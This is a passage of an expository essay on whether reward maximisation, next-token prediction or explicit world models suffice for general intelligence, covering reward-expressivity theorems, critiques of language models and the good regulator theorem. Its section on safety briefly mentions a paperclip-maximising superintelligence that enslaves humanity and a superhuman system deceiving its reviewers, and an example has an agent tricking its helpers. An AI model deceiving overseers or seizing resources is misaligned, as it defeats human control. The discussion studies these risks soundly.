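The total loss of Solomonoff's predictor is therefore at most the loss of any other predictor plus the length of that predictor's program. Suppose a 10,000-bit program contains the rules of Othello and gives each legal move equal probability. Over a million moves, with 8 legal each time, its loss is 3 million bits. The loss of Solomonoff's predictor would be at most 3,010,000 bits, or 3.01 bits per move, without any prior information that the data came from Othello.

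The guarantee covers only the loss on the sequence. If two programs give the same probabilities for everything in the barometer record, the record can't change their relative weights, so the shorter one keeps its larger weight. Treating the shorter explanation as the true one is a further assumption, though often a sensible one.

A trained network has no such guarantee. Solomonoff's predictor can't be built, because no computer can add up the forecasts of all possible programs. The inequality also requires the sum to include the true program. A network is a single function of limited size, and gradient descent may never come near the true program. Sutskever's description of training as a miniature version of the ideal compressor is an analogy, and the inequality doesn't carry over to networks. One contributor to *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, an online discussion of the comparison,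 expects that different combinations of network design, task and loss will need somewhat separate explanations of why they generalise.

### From predicting to acting

Speaking to Patel in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*), Sutton returned to the objection that prediction doesn't settle what an agent should do. He argued that next-token prediction is not a goal because it "doesn't change the world", and that without a goal there is no right thing to say. He also thought that models trained this way predict what a person would say rather than what will happen.

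Sutton's last point is more about the data than the loss. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on records of agents acting in text-based environments, so that it learned to predict how the environment would respond to an action. Its predictions were exactly right 99.9% of the time in a simulated household and 79% of the time in a simulated web shop, which is much more open-ended. Prediction can therefore produce a transition model, at least in simple worlds, if the data include actions and their results.

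The missing goal is a more serious problem. One reply is to include a goal in the predictor's input. For example, a network trained on chess games labelled with their results can be asked for the next move in a game that White goes on to win. But a network used this way can copy choices that succeeded through luck rather than skill. In a record of people's finances, many of those who became rich overnight had bought a lottery ticket. A network asked to continue the story of someone who becomes rich overnight may well have them buy one, even though tickets lose money on average. A safer method is to predict the outcome of each possible action and choose the best, but then someone has to supply a measure of what is best, which is very close to a reward.

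Sutskever also uses conditioning to answer the charge that a predictor can only copy people. In 2023 he suggested asking the network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. He expected it to extrapolate from ordinary people to a "pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely. But the training data contain nothing written by such a person, so the loss doesn't measure whether the extrapolation is right.

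The other reply is to train the predictor further with reward. Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, argued in October 2025 that imitation is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. That understates the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning, because a predictor's guesses don't change the data it learns from. His better, more practical argument is that reward training needs a starting point from which some attempts succeed, and predicting human text provides it. A system that never produces a correct proof, for example, never earns a reward for one. Patel compares human data to fossil fuels, which are finite but got industry to the point where it could build solar panels. This is a good defence of prediction as a foundation, but anyone who relies on it has given up the claim that prediction is enough.

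Sutskever had also become more cautious by November 2025. In a second interview with Patel, also titled *Ilya Sutskever*, he still described the training text as the whole world "as projected by people onto text". But he said that the models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that a fifteen-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of their data knows less but knows it more deeply. He noted that the data are finite, and doubted that a hundred times the scale would transform everything. Such shallow knowledge would be surprising if models with low loss had reliably learned the process behind the data, but it is what one would expect if training often produces simpler rules instead.

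Sutton's co-founder Khurram Javed also made a concession on Sequoia Capital's podcast in 2026, when he said that people can do as much pre-training as they want. His main complaint was that the models stop learning once people start to use them.

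## The view that one number is not enough

The arguments from reward and from prediction both rely on training that raises or lowers a single number. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply to Silver and his co-authors that one number is too few. They accept reward maximisation as a model of intelligence but want the reward to be a vector, a list with a separate number for each objective.

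Critics of the single-number view argue that real tasks involve conflicting objectives. A self-driving car, for example, has to keep journeys short, save energy and avoid harming people, animals and property. Adding these into one total can rule out good compromises, and an agent that receives only the total can't adapt quickly when its priorities change. They also point out that animals have many drives.

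### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Silver and colleagues deal with conflicting objectives by noting that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of them. To see what this leaves out, suppose that two neighbours, Ann and Ben, share a garden and have three plans for it. The first is worth 10 to Ann and nothing to Ben, or (10, 0) for short. The second is worth (0, 10) and the third (4, 4). If Ann's score gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and Ben's gets 1 − w, the three plans score

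10w, 10(1 − w) and 4.

Either 10w or 10(1 − w) is always at least 5, so no weights select the third plan. But someone who cares about the worse-off neighbour would prefer it, because each of the other plans leaves one neighbour with nothing.

If we score each plan by the lower of its two numbers, the plans get 0, 0 and 4, and the third is selected. The minimum is also a single number, so the example counts against weighted sums but not against scalars in general. Vamplew and colleagues are right about the "weighted combinations" in the 2021 article, but their title claims more than this argument supports.

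Weighted sums miss only compromises that fall below the straight line between the other options, as (4, 4) does. If the third plan were worth (6, 6), equal weights would select it. If the neighbours could switch plans every year, alternating between the first two would give each an average of 5, which is better than 4. The problem is therefore most serious for choices that people make only once, or where a bad year for one person can't be made up later.

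### Strict priorities

Vamplew and colleagues also say that no scalar can represent a lexicographic preference, which puts one objective strictly before another. For example, a taxi company might rank journeys by safety and use speed only to break ties.

Whether a scalar can represent this depends on how finely the company measures safety and speed. If both are whole numbers and speed runs from 0 to 100, this formula works:

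score = 101 × safety + speed

One more point of safety adds 101, which is more than any gain in speed can add.

If safety and speed both vary continuously, no formula works, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) note in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. At each level of safety, the scores of the slowest and fastest journeys would mark the ends of an interval on the number line, and the intervals for different levels could not overlap. Each interval would contain a fraction that lies in none of the others, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of safety. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions.

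Even when there are only a few outcomes, their probabilities can vary continuously. Suppose a ride can be fast, slow or end in a crash, and the company scores these as 2, 1 and −1,000,000. A taxi that maximises its average score will accept a crash risk of up to just under one in a million to go fast. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. Shakerinava and colleagues define a "Safety First" goal that rules out any risk of the unsafe outcome if a safe option exists. No finite penalty can express this goal. Hausner proved in 1954 that such preferences can still be represented by a list of numbers, compared in order of priority.

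Probably few people hold such a goal. A taxi that put safety strictly first would take an hour's detour for the tiniest reduction in risk. Since two routes almost never carry exactly the same risk, speed would hardly ever affect its choice. A very large penalty for risk is probably closer to what most passengers want. If the taxi has finitely many options, a large enough penalty can also reproduce the strict ranking exactly, because there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them.

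### What a reward can express

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, not just a score for each outcome, and the rewards have to add up to the right total. Engineers usually use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

Suppose a robot gardener can do one point's worth of work for either of two neighbours, Ann or Ben, at each step, and we want to maximise the lower of their two totals. If Ann has one point and Ben has none, a point for Ben raises the lower total from 0 to 1, but another point for Ben adds nothing. The same action is worth 1 or 0 depending on what the robot did before, so a Markov reward can't express the goal unless the state includes the running totals.

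In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove that some tasks, in some environments, have no Markov reward that captures them. This is true whether the task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They assume finitely many states, a fixed discount factor, and deterministic rewards and policies. They compare policies by their return from the starting state and ignore how the agent learns.

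In a simplified version of one of their examples, a robot visits two rooms in turn and paints each red or blue. The rooms should end up different colours, but either room can be the red one. A Markov reward depends only on the current room and the colour chosen there, so there are four rewards to set. The two good results together use each reward once, and so do the two bad results. Both pairs therefore have the same total, so the good results can't both score higher than the bad ones.

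Abel and colleagues also found failures among random sets of acceptable policies. They drew 200 sets for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The paint problem can be fixed simply by including the first room's colour in the state.

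Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a Markov reward can express it if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

1. Any two gambles can be compared, even if the verdict is that they are equally good.
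2. The preferences don't go round in a circle.
3. If A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.
4. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

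The value u of a history then has the form

u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest)

where r is the reward and γ is a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

The paint goal breaks the fifth condition. If the first room is red, blue is better than red for the second, but if the first room is blue, red is better. No factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference. "Safety First" breaks the fourth condition, because no gamble that includes a crash is as good as a slow, safe ride.

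If only the fifth condition fails, a single number is still enough, provided that the reward can depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for each step as the amount by which it changes the value of the history so far:

r = u(history with the new step) − u(history before it)

For the robot gardener, this is the increase in the lower total. The drawback is that whoever calculates the reward may have to remember everything that has happened.

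Some goals can't be expressed as a return even with unlimited memory. Suppose we judge the garden plans by the lower of the neighbours' *expected* scores. The plans worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) both score 0, but tossing a coin between them gives each neighbour an expected score of 5, so the coin toss is better than either plan. This breaks the third condition, under which a gamble between two equally good options is no better than either. A return can't express this preference, because the average of two equal returns is the same number. The goal isn't absurd, since parents toss coins to decide which child gets the last sweet. Bowling and colleagues find the same problem with some goals that limit an average cost.

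*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines whether a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as a goal that combines several expected returns, with the same states and discount factor. It proves that only a weighted sum of the original rewards can do this. So no single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by the lower of two expected returns, except in special cases such as when one objective always has the lower return.

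Skalse and Abate also prove that replacing one Markov reward with another cannot make an agent more cautious if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the new return must rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions as the old one did. Under these conditions, the new return must be the old one multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, which leaves the agent's attitude to risk unchanged. For example, someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Maximising the expected square root of the old return would produce this preference, but no Markov reward that meets the conditions has that square root as its return.

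The theorem applies to Markov rewards, which are the usual choice in practice. The 2021 article by Silver and colleagues defines the reward more broadly, as part of what the environment sends back, and the environment may respond to the entire history. Rewards in this broader sense can represent "risk-averse utilities", as the article says. For example, a single reward at the end, equal to the square root of the total, favours the certain 5, which gives about 2.2, over the gamble, which gives about 1.7 on average.

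Skalse and Abate's last group of goals concerns what an agent could do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A designer who knows the environment in advance can write a suitable reward by penalising every state from which the agent cannot return. But no single reward works in all environments, because those states differ between them. This limitation matters because reinforcement learning is most useful when nobody has complete knowledge of the environment.

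These results are about ranking many policies correctly, which is much harder than getting one good policy. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that isn't random and depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. For example, if we want two rooms to be different colours, we can reward red in the first and blue in the second. Skalse and Abate still prefer to require the full ranking, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so it matters which imperfect policies the reward favours.

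### Expressing goals and producing abilities

The theorems above test the reward hypothesis, which is about whether goals can be expressed as a reward, and which is false if even one reasonable goal can't be. They don't test the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is about the abilities that pursuing a goal produces. That hypothesis requires only that some of the goals that can be expressed demand many abilities, and collecting pebbles may be one of them.

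An agent can acquire a goal that can't be expressed as a reward, as a means to one that can. For example, if the tide sometimes cuts off a beach, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles has good reason to make sure it can always get back. Its designer doesn't need to express that goal as a reward, because the agent would collect fewer pebbles if it were stranded.

The theorems matter more to anyone who wants to build AI that can pursue any goal people choose. Bowling and colleagues point out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and every goal is a reward to maximise, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Goals that break the theorems' conditions are exceptions to that argument, but they don't show that training on one reward produces narrow agents. Abel and colleagues leave it to future work whether reward can induce the right kinds of cognition as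 well as behaviour.

Some of Vamplew and colleagues' arguments are directly about abilities. They agree that a scalar reward can produce knowledge, learning, imitation and even the development and use of language. But they doubt that it accounts for the full complexity of human language, because speakers have to balance conflicting aims, such as persuading someone today while keeping their trust. This argument is weak, because a single reward can create the same conflict. A pebble collector that tricks its helpers gets more pebbles this week but fewer next year, so it has to weigh persuasion against trust to maximise its total.

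Their argument about changing priorities is better. Suppose a delivery agent scores each route by the time it saves minus the fuel it uses. Route A scores 8 − 5 = 3 and route B scores 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent takes B. Then fuel becomes cheap and its weight falls from 1 to 0.2. Route A now scores 7 and route B scores 4.8. If the agent recorded time and fuel separately, it can switch to A at once. If it recorded only the totals, 3 and 4, it can't work out the new scores and may have to try both routes again.

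Engineers can reduce this problem without a vector reward by including the price of fuel in the agent's observations and varying it during training. The single reward then favours a policy that responds to the price. This doesn't help if the change involves something that never varied in training, but nor does a vector reward if nobody listed the relevant objective. An agent with a vector reward also has to combine its objectives when it acts, and Vamplew and colleagues give theirs a utility function to do this. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to combine the objectives before or after learning. Combining them later makes the agent more flexible, but that doesn't show that an agent trained on a single combined reward must lack general intelligence.

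### Many drives and one measure of fitness

If intelligence needs several rewards, animals should have them. Vamplew and colleagues point to hunger, thirst, social bonding and sex, which they argue can't be reduced to one objective. Even eating salt involves several signals, which come from taste receptors, the gut and detectors that monitor the concentration of the blood. Drives also work at different speeds, since an animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days.

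They find no good candidate for a single reward signal in the brain. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, is often suggested, but the brain releases it when a reward is better than expected, so it resembles the temporal-difference error more than the reward. A region at the front of the brain may compare different goods in a common currency, but the exchange rate depends on context. Food, for example, is worth more to a hungry animal.

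A single reward can produce a changing exchange rate if it depends on the state of the body. Suppose an animal's total need is hunger² + thirst², and its reward is the reduction in that total. With hunger at 8 and thirst at 2, eating enough to lower hunger by 1 earns 64 − 49 = 15, and drinking enough to lower thirst by 1 earns 4 − 1 = 3. Swapping the two levels would swap the rewards. Changing exchange rates therefore don't rule out a single reward in the brain, though this example doesn't show that brains work this way.

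A more basic reply starts from Vamplew and colleagues' own description of evolution as optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness. If selection on that one quantity produced animals with many drives, the drives can't show that one quantity is insufficient. They may be part of the solution that selection produced, like eyes and memory.

Vamplew and colleagues largely accept this reply. They agree that an agent trained on a single number might develop internal rewards of its own, and that these would help by giving it feedback sooner. An animal that enjoys the taste of a nutrient, for example, gets feedback immediately, long before the nutrient benefits its survival. But they object that an artificial agent would have to modify its own internal structure to develop such rewards, so engineers would do better to design separate rewards themselves. That may be good engineering advice,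 but in giving it they concede that one number could be enough in principle.

The evolutionary reply also doesn't show how fast an agent could learn from satiation alone, because evolution built the drives over a vast number of lives. A learned value function could partly replace taste, but the agent would have to learn it from experience that a newborn animal doesn't need.

### The safety argument

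Vamplew and colleagues also argue that even if a scalar reward could produce general intelligence, using one would be too dangerous. They compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment about a superintelligent agent that enslaves humanity and uses up all resources to make paperclips. They propose instead that an agent learn a range of policies for different trade-offs between its objectives, and that people choose among these policies and review the results afterwards. Because the agent keeps its objectives separate, it can report which trade-off led to a bad decision, or defer to a person when it is unsure which trade-off they would want.

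This argument against single rewards assumes that they might work. Separate objectives would probably make an agent's mistakes easier to diagnose, but they protect only what someone remembered to list, and someone still has to decide how to trade them off. Glukhov, who also thinks that real agents' rewards always have several dimensions, expects that those decisions will usually have to come from outside the agent. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superhuman system might deceive the people reviewing it, and that their approach would not guarantee control.

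## The views that networks lack world models or can do without them

Vamplew and colleagues dispute how many numbers training should use, but they expect trained agents to learn about their environment. Many critics of language models doubt even that, although people often confuse three different claims. Some critics hold that networks trained on text learn patterns in the text but no model of what it describes. Others hold that intelligence requires a world model, which engineers must design or train for explicitly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks held that most capable behaviour doesn't need a world model, in which case it hardly matters whether language models lack one.

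### The argument from form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They build on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's 1990 point that someone who knows no Chinese couldn't learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary alone. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to achieve with it. To understand e is to recover i. A system trained only to predict text is given many e's but no i's, so they conclude that it can't learn the pairs, however much text it gets.

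Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can manage small talk, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B did to similar messages. When a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it A's question.

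The octopus almost certainly couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, since nothing sent over the cable links the word to the object. But it might still have worked out that coconuts are heavy and that a stretched rope pulls back, if the messages reflected these facts. It would then have a model of the islands, even though it couldn't connect that model to the real places. The Othello network is in much the same position, because its activity tracks the discs although it has never received an image of a board. So the argument about meaning doesn't rule out a world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it.

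Bender and Koller also expect the octopus to fail in conversation, because people always have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. They overlook the possibility that it could work out replies using general rules, without memorising them or having grounded understanding, much as a calculator works out sums whose answers nobody has stored in it.

Their example from programming has a similar weakness. They argue that a model trained only on Java code could not learn to run a program, because the code doesn't show what programs do. They acknowledge that collections of code include unit tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs, but say developers would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret them. Training the model to predict code may make this unnecessary, because a network that has learned what a function does can better predict the results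 in that function's tests.

It is also unclear what success would change their minds. They acknowledge that accurate translation learned from separate, unpaired texts in two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest it might instead show that translation doesn't require understanding. Current chatbots can answer A's question about the bear sensibly, but many were also trained on images and human feedback, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

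### Failure in unfamiliar situations

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes the easier-to-test claim that language models have no world models. In his 2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, he defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" representation of a set of entities. An ant has one when it keeps track of its position as it wanders, so that it can walk straight home.

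Marcus's main example is chess. Only 20 positions are possible after White's first move, so memory of past games is a good guide in the opening. By the middle of the game, billions are possible, and language models begin to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained to Marcus that a queen can't jump over a knight, but in a reader's game it moved its queen over a knight. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to play illegally after four moves in one game and six in another.

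These failures show that the systems didn't reliably use a correct representation of the board, but the systems may still have represented it in some form. A network that chose a legal move 99 times out of 100 would make at least one illegal move in about a third of games in which it had 40 turns.

Marcus's definition is also more demanding than most. He wants to be able to point to where a system stores all its information about a particular person. A language model predicting the next move in a board game has the earlier moves as input, so it could work out the board afresh each time without keeping a lasting record. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg could count this recomputed board as a world model, but Marcus would not. He also doubts that a transition model is enough for general intelligence, and wants something closer to a physics engine, which represents particular objects and their properties.

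In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, 蒋 (2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, finds that language models make many mistakes about space and physical scenes, for example when a user uploads a map and asks about it. But she thinks "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks. She says nobody knows what such a model should include, or whether representing physical reality would produce general intelligence. Part of the problem is measurement, which she also discusses in an interview in Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

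Marcus has since changed his position somewhat. In 2025 he wrote that language models never form proper world models of anything. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, creates and manipulates symbolic world models. He relies on ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. In one puzzle, Astra kept compact notes on the puzzle's state and what each control did. It scored 63% on the whole set, or 99% with different supporting software.

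Marcus, who has argued for symbolic world models for years, calls this vindication. It supports his view that such models are useful, but counts against his claim that systems of this kind don't form them. He points out that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so we can't tell whether the note-taking came from ordinary training or engineers trained Astra specifically to do it. Written notes also don't show whether the network's internal activity contains a similar model. Marcus thinks the key question is how robust the ability is.

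The best reply to the surface-regularity view is that a network can have a partial model. Downes (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, summarises a paper in which Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue that language models do form internal representations of the state of the world, using many parallel mechanisms and without the human preference for a single overriding principle. Such a network could track most boards correctly and still get a rare one wrong.

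Occasional errors therefore don't settle the question. If the surface-regularity view is right, performance should collapse when a situation is unlike anything in the training text, even if the same rules apply. A simple probe should also recover the state no better from the network than from the words themselves. Someone who thinks prediction produces world models would deny both.

### World models that engineers train on purpose

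Yann LeCun, who left Meta as its chief AI scientist in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, agrees that text prediction falls short, but he wants to replace it with a different kind of learned prediction. On a 2026 podcast quoted in AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026), he described a world model as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions", which makes it a transition model.

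LeCun set out his design in 2022. As Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, describe it, the world model fills in missing information about the present state and predicts the states that would follow from imagined actions. The agent can then plan as follows:

1. Estimate the present state s₀ from what the sensors show.
2. Imagine a series of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.
3. Predict each new state with the world model g, so that sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ).
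4. Add up the costs C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ), where C is high for states that the agent should avoid.
5. Look for actions that lower the total, take the first of them, observe the result and plan again.

A world model that predicts every pixel can reduce its error more by modelling flickering leaves than by locating a car. Suppose a camera records 10,000 black or white pixels. A white car covers 100 of them, and leaves flicker almost at random across 9,000. If the network predicts 0.5 for every leaf pixel, its squared error is 0.25 per pixel, or 2,250 in total. Putting the car in completely the wrong place adds only 200. But if the leaves are slightly predictable and the network reduces their average error from 0.25 to 0.22, the total falls by 270.

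LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder f, turns each image into a much shorter list of numbers, and the world model g predicts the next list instead of the next image. Its basic loss is

‖f(next image) − g(f(present image), action)‖²

The encoder can keep the car's position and speed and discard the leaves. Text also has unpredictable details. After "the glass fell and", a language model has to divide its probability among "broke", "shattered" and "smashed", whereas an encoder could represent all three in nearly the same way.

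An encoder can minimise this loss by producing zeros for every image, which makes prediction perfect but the representation useless. Designers therefore need another condition, such as a penalty for giving different images the same representation. They also can't be sure that the encoder discards the right details, since the leaves may matter to someone who wants to know about the wind.

An abstract representation also doesn't add information that the data lack. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* gives the example of a video of a shop with rotting fish, which shows neither the broken freezer at the back nor the smell. An encoder trained on that video therefore wouldn't detect the smell.

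LeCun's proposal is still compatible with training on a single number. The prediction error and the penalty add up to one loss, and the planner minimises one total cost. He disagrees with Sutskever about what the number should measure and which components the system should have.

Marcus shares LeCun's goal of building world models but thinks his design, JEPA, is just another opaque network. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he argues that a world model needs explicit knowledge of time, space, causes, people and objects, which a program can look up directly. He favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with hand-written symbolic methods. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he cites a Tufts University test on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version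 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best robot-control network. The hybrid also solved a four-block version it had not seen before in 78% of attempts, while the networks never solved it. But the puzzle has a few exact rules, so it suits symbolic planning unusually well.

### Knowledge of objects and causes

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman made a related case in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argue that people learn quickly because, from infancy, they expect objects to persist and not to pass through each other, and expect other people to have goals. Lake and his colleagues call these expectations "start-up software" and don't insist that all of them are innate. They argue that people build on these expectations by forming models of what causes what.

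One example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's DQN, a network trained on the game score, had about 924 hours of play, while the professional player it was compared with had about two hours of practice. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest score or only just beating a friend, but DQN would have to train again.

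Tenenbaum still thinks language alone is not enough. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) describes today's investment in AI as a bet that superhuman ability could emerge just from learning patterns in language at a large enough scale. He would add probabilistic programs, which describe how a situation could have come about, including the parts that happen by chance.

LeCun, Marcus and Lake's group disagree about how much to build into a system, but they all predict that one without a deliberately designed or trained world model will fail at planning when it meets new combinations of actions or new goals. They also predict that more text won't solve the problem. Alaswad and colleagues give one reason. If a system gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps right in a row with probability pⁿ, which is about 37% for p = 0.99 and n = 100. They argue that an explicit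 state would let the system notice when its predictions differ from what it observes and correct them. But a language model that reads the result of each action can also correct itself, so the calculation applies only when the model acts without checking the results.

The best reply is Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" from the history of AI, that general methods with a lot of computation usually work better than attempts to recreate human thinking by hand, as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes it. This is a stronger argument against Marcus's hand-written knowledge than against LeCun's module, which learns its contents. A special module may also be unnecessary, since Li, Wang and colleagues trained a language model on records of actions with the ordinary next-token loss, and it learned to predict the results of those actions. But the researchers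 chose the data for that purpose, so they did train for a world model explicitly.

### The world as its own model

Brooks took the difficulty of building world models as a reason to do without them. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he argued that a robot can usually look at the world instead of relying on a stored description that soon goes out of date. His group at MIT built robots from layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The layers worked without a central planner that used a map to direct them.

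Another of the group's robots, Herbert, collected drink cans. Its hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, and its arm pulled back in response to the hand closing. If someone handed Herbert a can, it carried on as though it had found the can itself. A robot following a stored plan might have kept reaching for a can it already held.

Brooks also argued from evolution, which took far longer to produce animals that move and react well than to get from those animals to human language and expertise. He thought the later abilities must therefore be fairly simple once the earlier ones exist. But the time evolution took is weak evidence of difficulty, because it also depends on chance and on what natural selection favoured.

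Some modern AI systems can work in a similar way. A program that edits code can reread a file before each change, so it doesn't need to remember what the file contains. But the best reply to Brooks is that an agent can't always get the information it needs by looking at the world. Someone deciding whether to cross a frozen lake can't safely find out if the ice will hold by walking across it, and the squirrel can't see the nuts it buried in autumn. Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents that achieve many multi-step goals makes this objection more general.

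If Brooks is right, we should find competent systems with no recoverable model. Marcus and LeCun would not expect this of a generally intelligent system. A probe's failure to find a model is poor evidence for Brooks's view, since the network may store the state in a form the probe can't read. Reports of inner models in people can be ambiguous too. Martin Hebert, a roboticist quoted by AP, says the body has a general model of how to walk, which lets it adapt to a sore knee without thought. Brooks could describe the same ability as a set of reflexes that respond to the knee.

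A better test is to interrupt the agent's view of the world. If its camera goes dark for a few seconds, a robot with a transition model can estimate how things have moved and keep acting sensibly for a while. A robot that relies on looking has only its last image or its reflexes, so it should start making mistakes as soon as something important moves.

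## Whether a capable agent must contain a model of its environment

Brooks's robots worked without a stored model, but each did only a few simple things. Several researchers have tried to prove that any agent much more capable than these robots must contain a model of its environment, whatever its design or training. The proofs so far use different definitions of a capable agent and of a model.

### The good regulator theorem

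*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the best-known early attempt to show that a capable agent must contain a model of its environment. A regulator is anything that keeps a system's outcomes steady despite disturbances, such as a greenhouse thermostat. Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

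Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the outcomes hardly vary. Suppose that on cold days the controller sometimes sets the heater to high (giving 20°C) and sometimes to low (giving 12°C). If 20°C is the more common temperature overall, choosing high on every cold day would make the temperatures less varied, so the mixture can't be optimal. The best controller therefore never mixes settings that lead to different temperatures in the same weather. If several settings lead to the same temperature, it can use just one without doing worse. The simplest of the best controllers thus has one setting for each kind of weather. They call it a model because its settings are a function of the weather.

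This is much less than the title suggests, because a function can give the same output for every input. If the greenhouse is so well insulated that the low setting always gives 20°C, a controller stuck on low is optimal. It then counts as a model of the weather, although its setting reveals nothing about the weather. Entropy also measures only steadiness, so a controller that held the greenhouse at exactly −10°C and killed every plant would be a perfect regulator. Even a controller with a different setting for each kind of weather needs no transition model, because it needs no information about how the weather will change.

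In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth says that Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to systems with noisy outcomes, but it still allows a controller that stays on low whatever the system does.

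Wentworth also offers a repair, in which limited memory forces the regulator to build a real model. Suppose the greenhouse controller must compress a month of readings into a small memory before it learns which of many plants it will look after. It has no room to store a separate answer for every plant, so it does best to store what the readings imply about the greenhouse. The variety of possible tasks makes the model necessary, and later theorems rely on the same idea.

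Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model. They prove that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at regulation as having beliefs about its environment, which preserves something of Conant and Ashby's intuition. But this interpretation may reveal little about what the agent has learned, since, as Richens and colleagues note, an observer can assign beliefs and goals even to an agent that acts at random. A more useful theorem would show that the agent's behaviour contains correct information about the environment.

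### Adapting to a changed environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions when that environment changes. A causal model describes correlations and predicts what will happen if someone intervenes. In the barometer example, the records couldn't show whether the falling needle caused the storms. But a sailor who still makes good decisions after someone pushes the needle down by hand must be ignoring the needle in that case, so the sailor's decisions show that the needle doesn't cause storms.

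The decisions can reveal probabilities too. Suppose an agent has to bet on "storm" or "no storm" without seeing anything, and storms occur 30% of the time. Now suppose someone causes a storm with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The chance of a storm becomes

q + 0.3(1 − q)

An agent that takes this into account should switch its bet to "storm" when the chance passes one half, at q = 2/7, or about 0.29. Anyone who sees where the agent switches can work backwards to the 30%.

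Richens and Everitt consider an agent that chooses optimally after every change of this kind to any variable, and after every random mixture of such changes. For almost all decision problems, the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that affects the agent's score can be recovered from its choices. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects the spread of the results but never their average. If the agent falls slightly short of the best score, the possible error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

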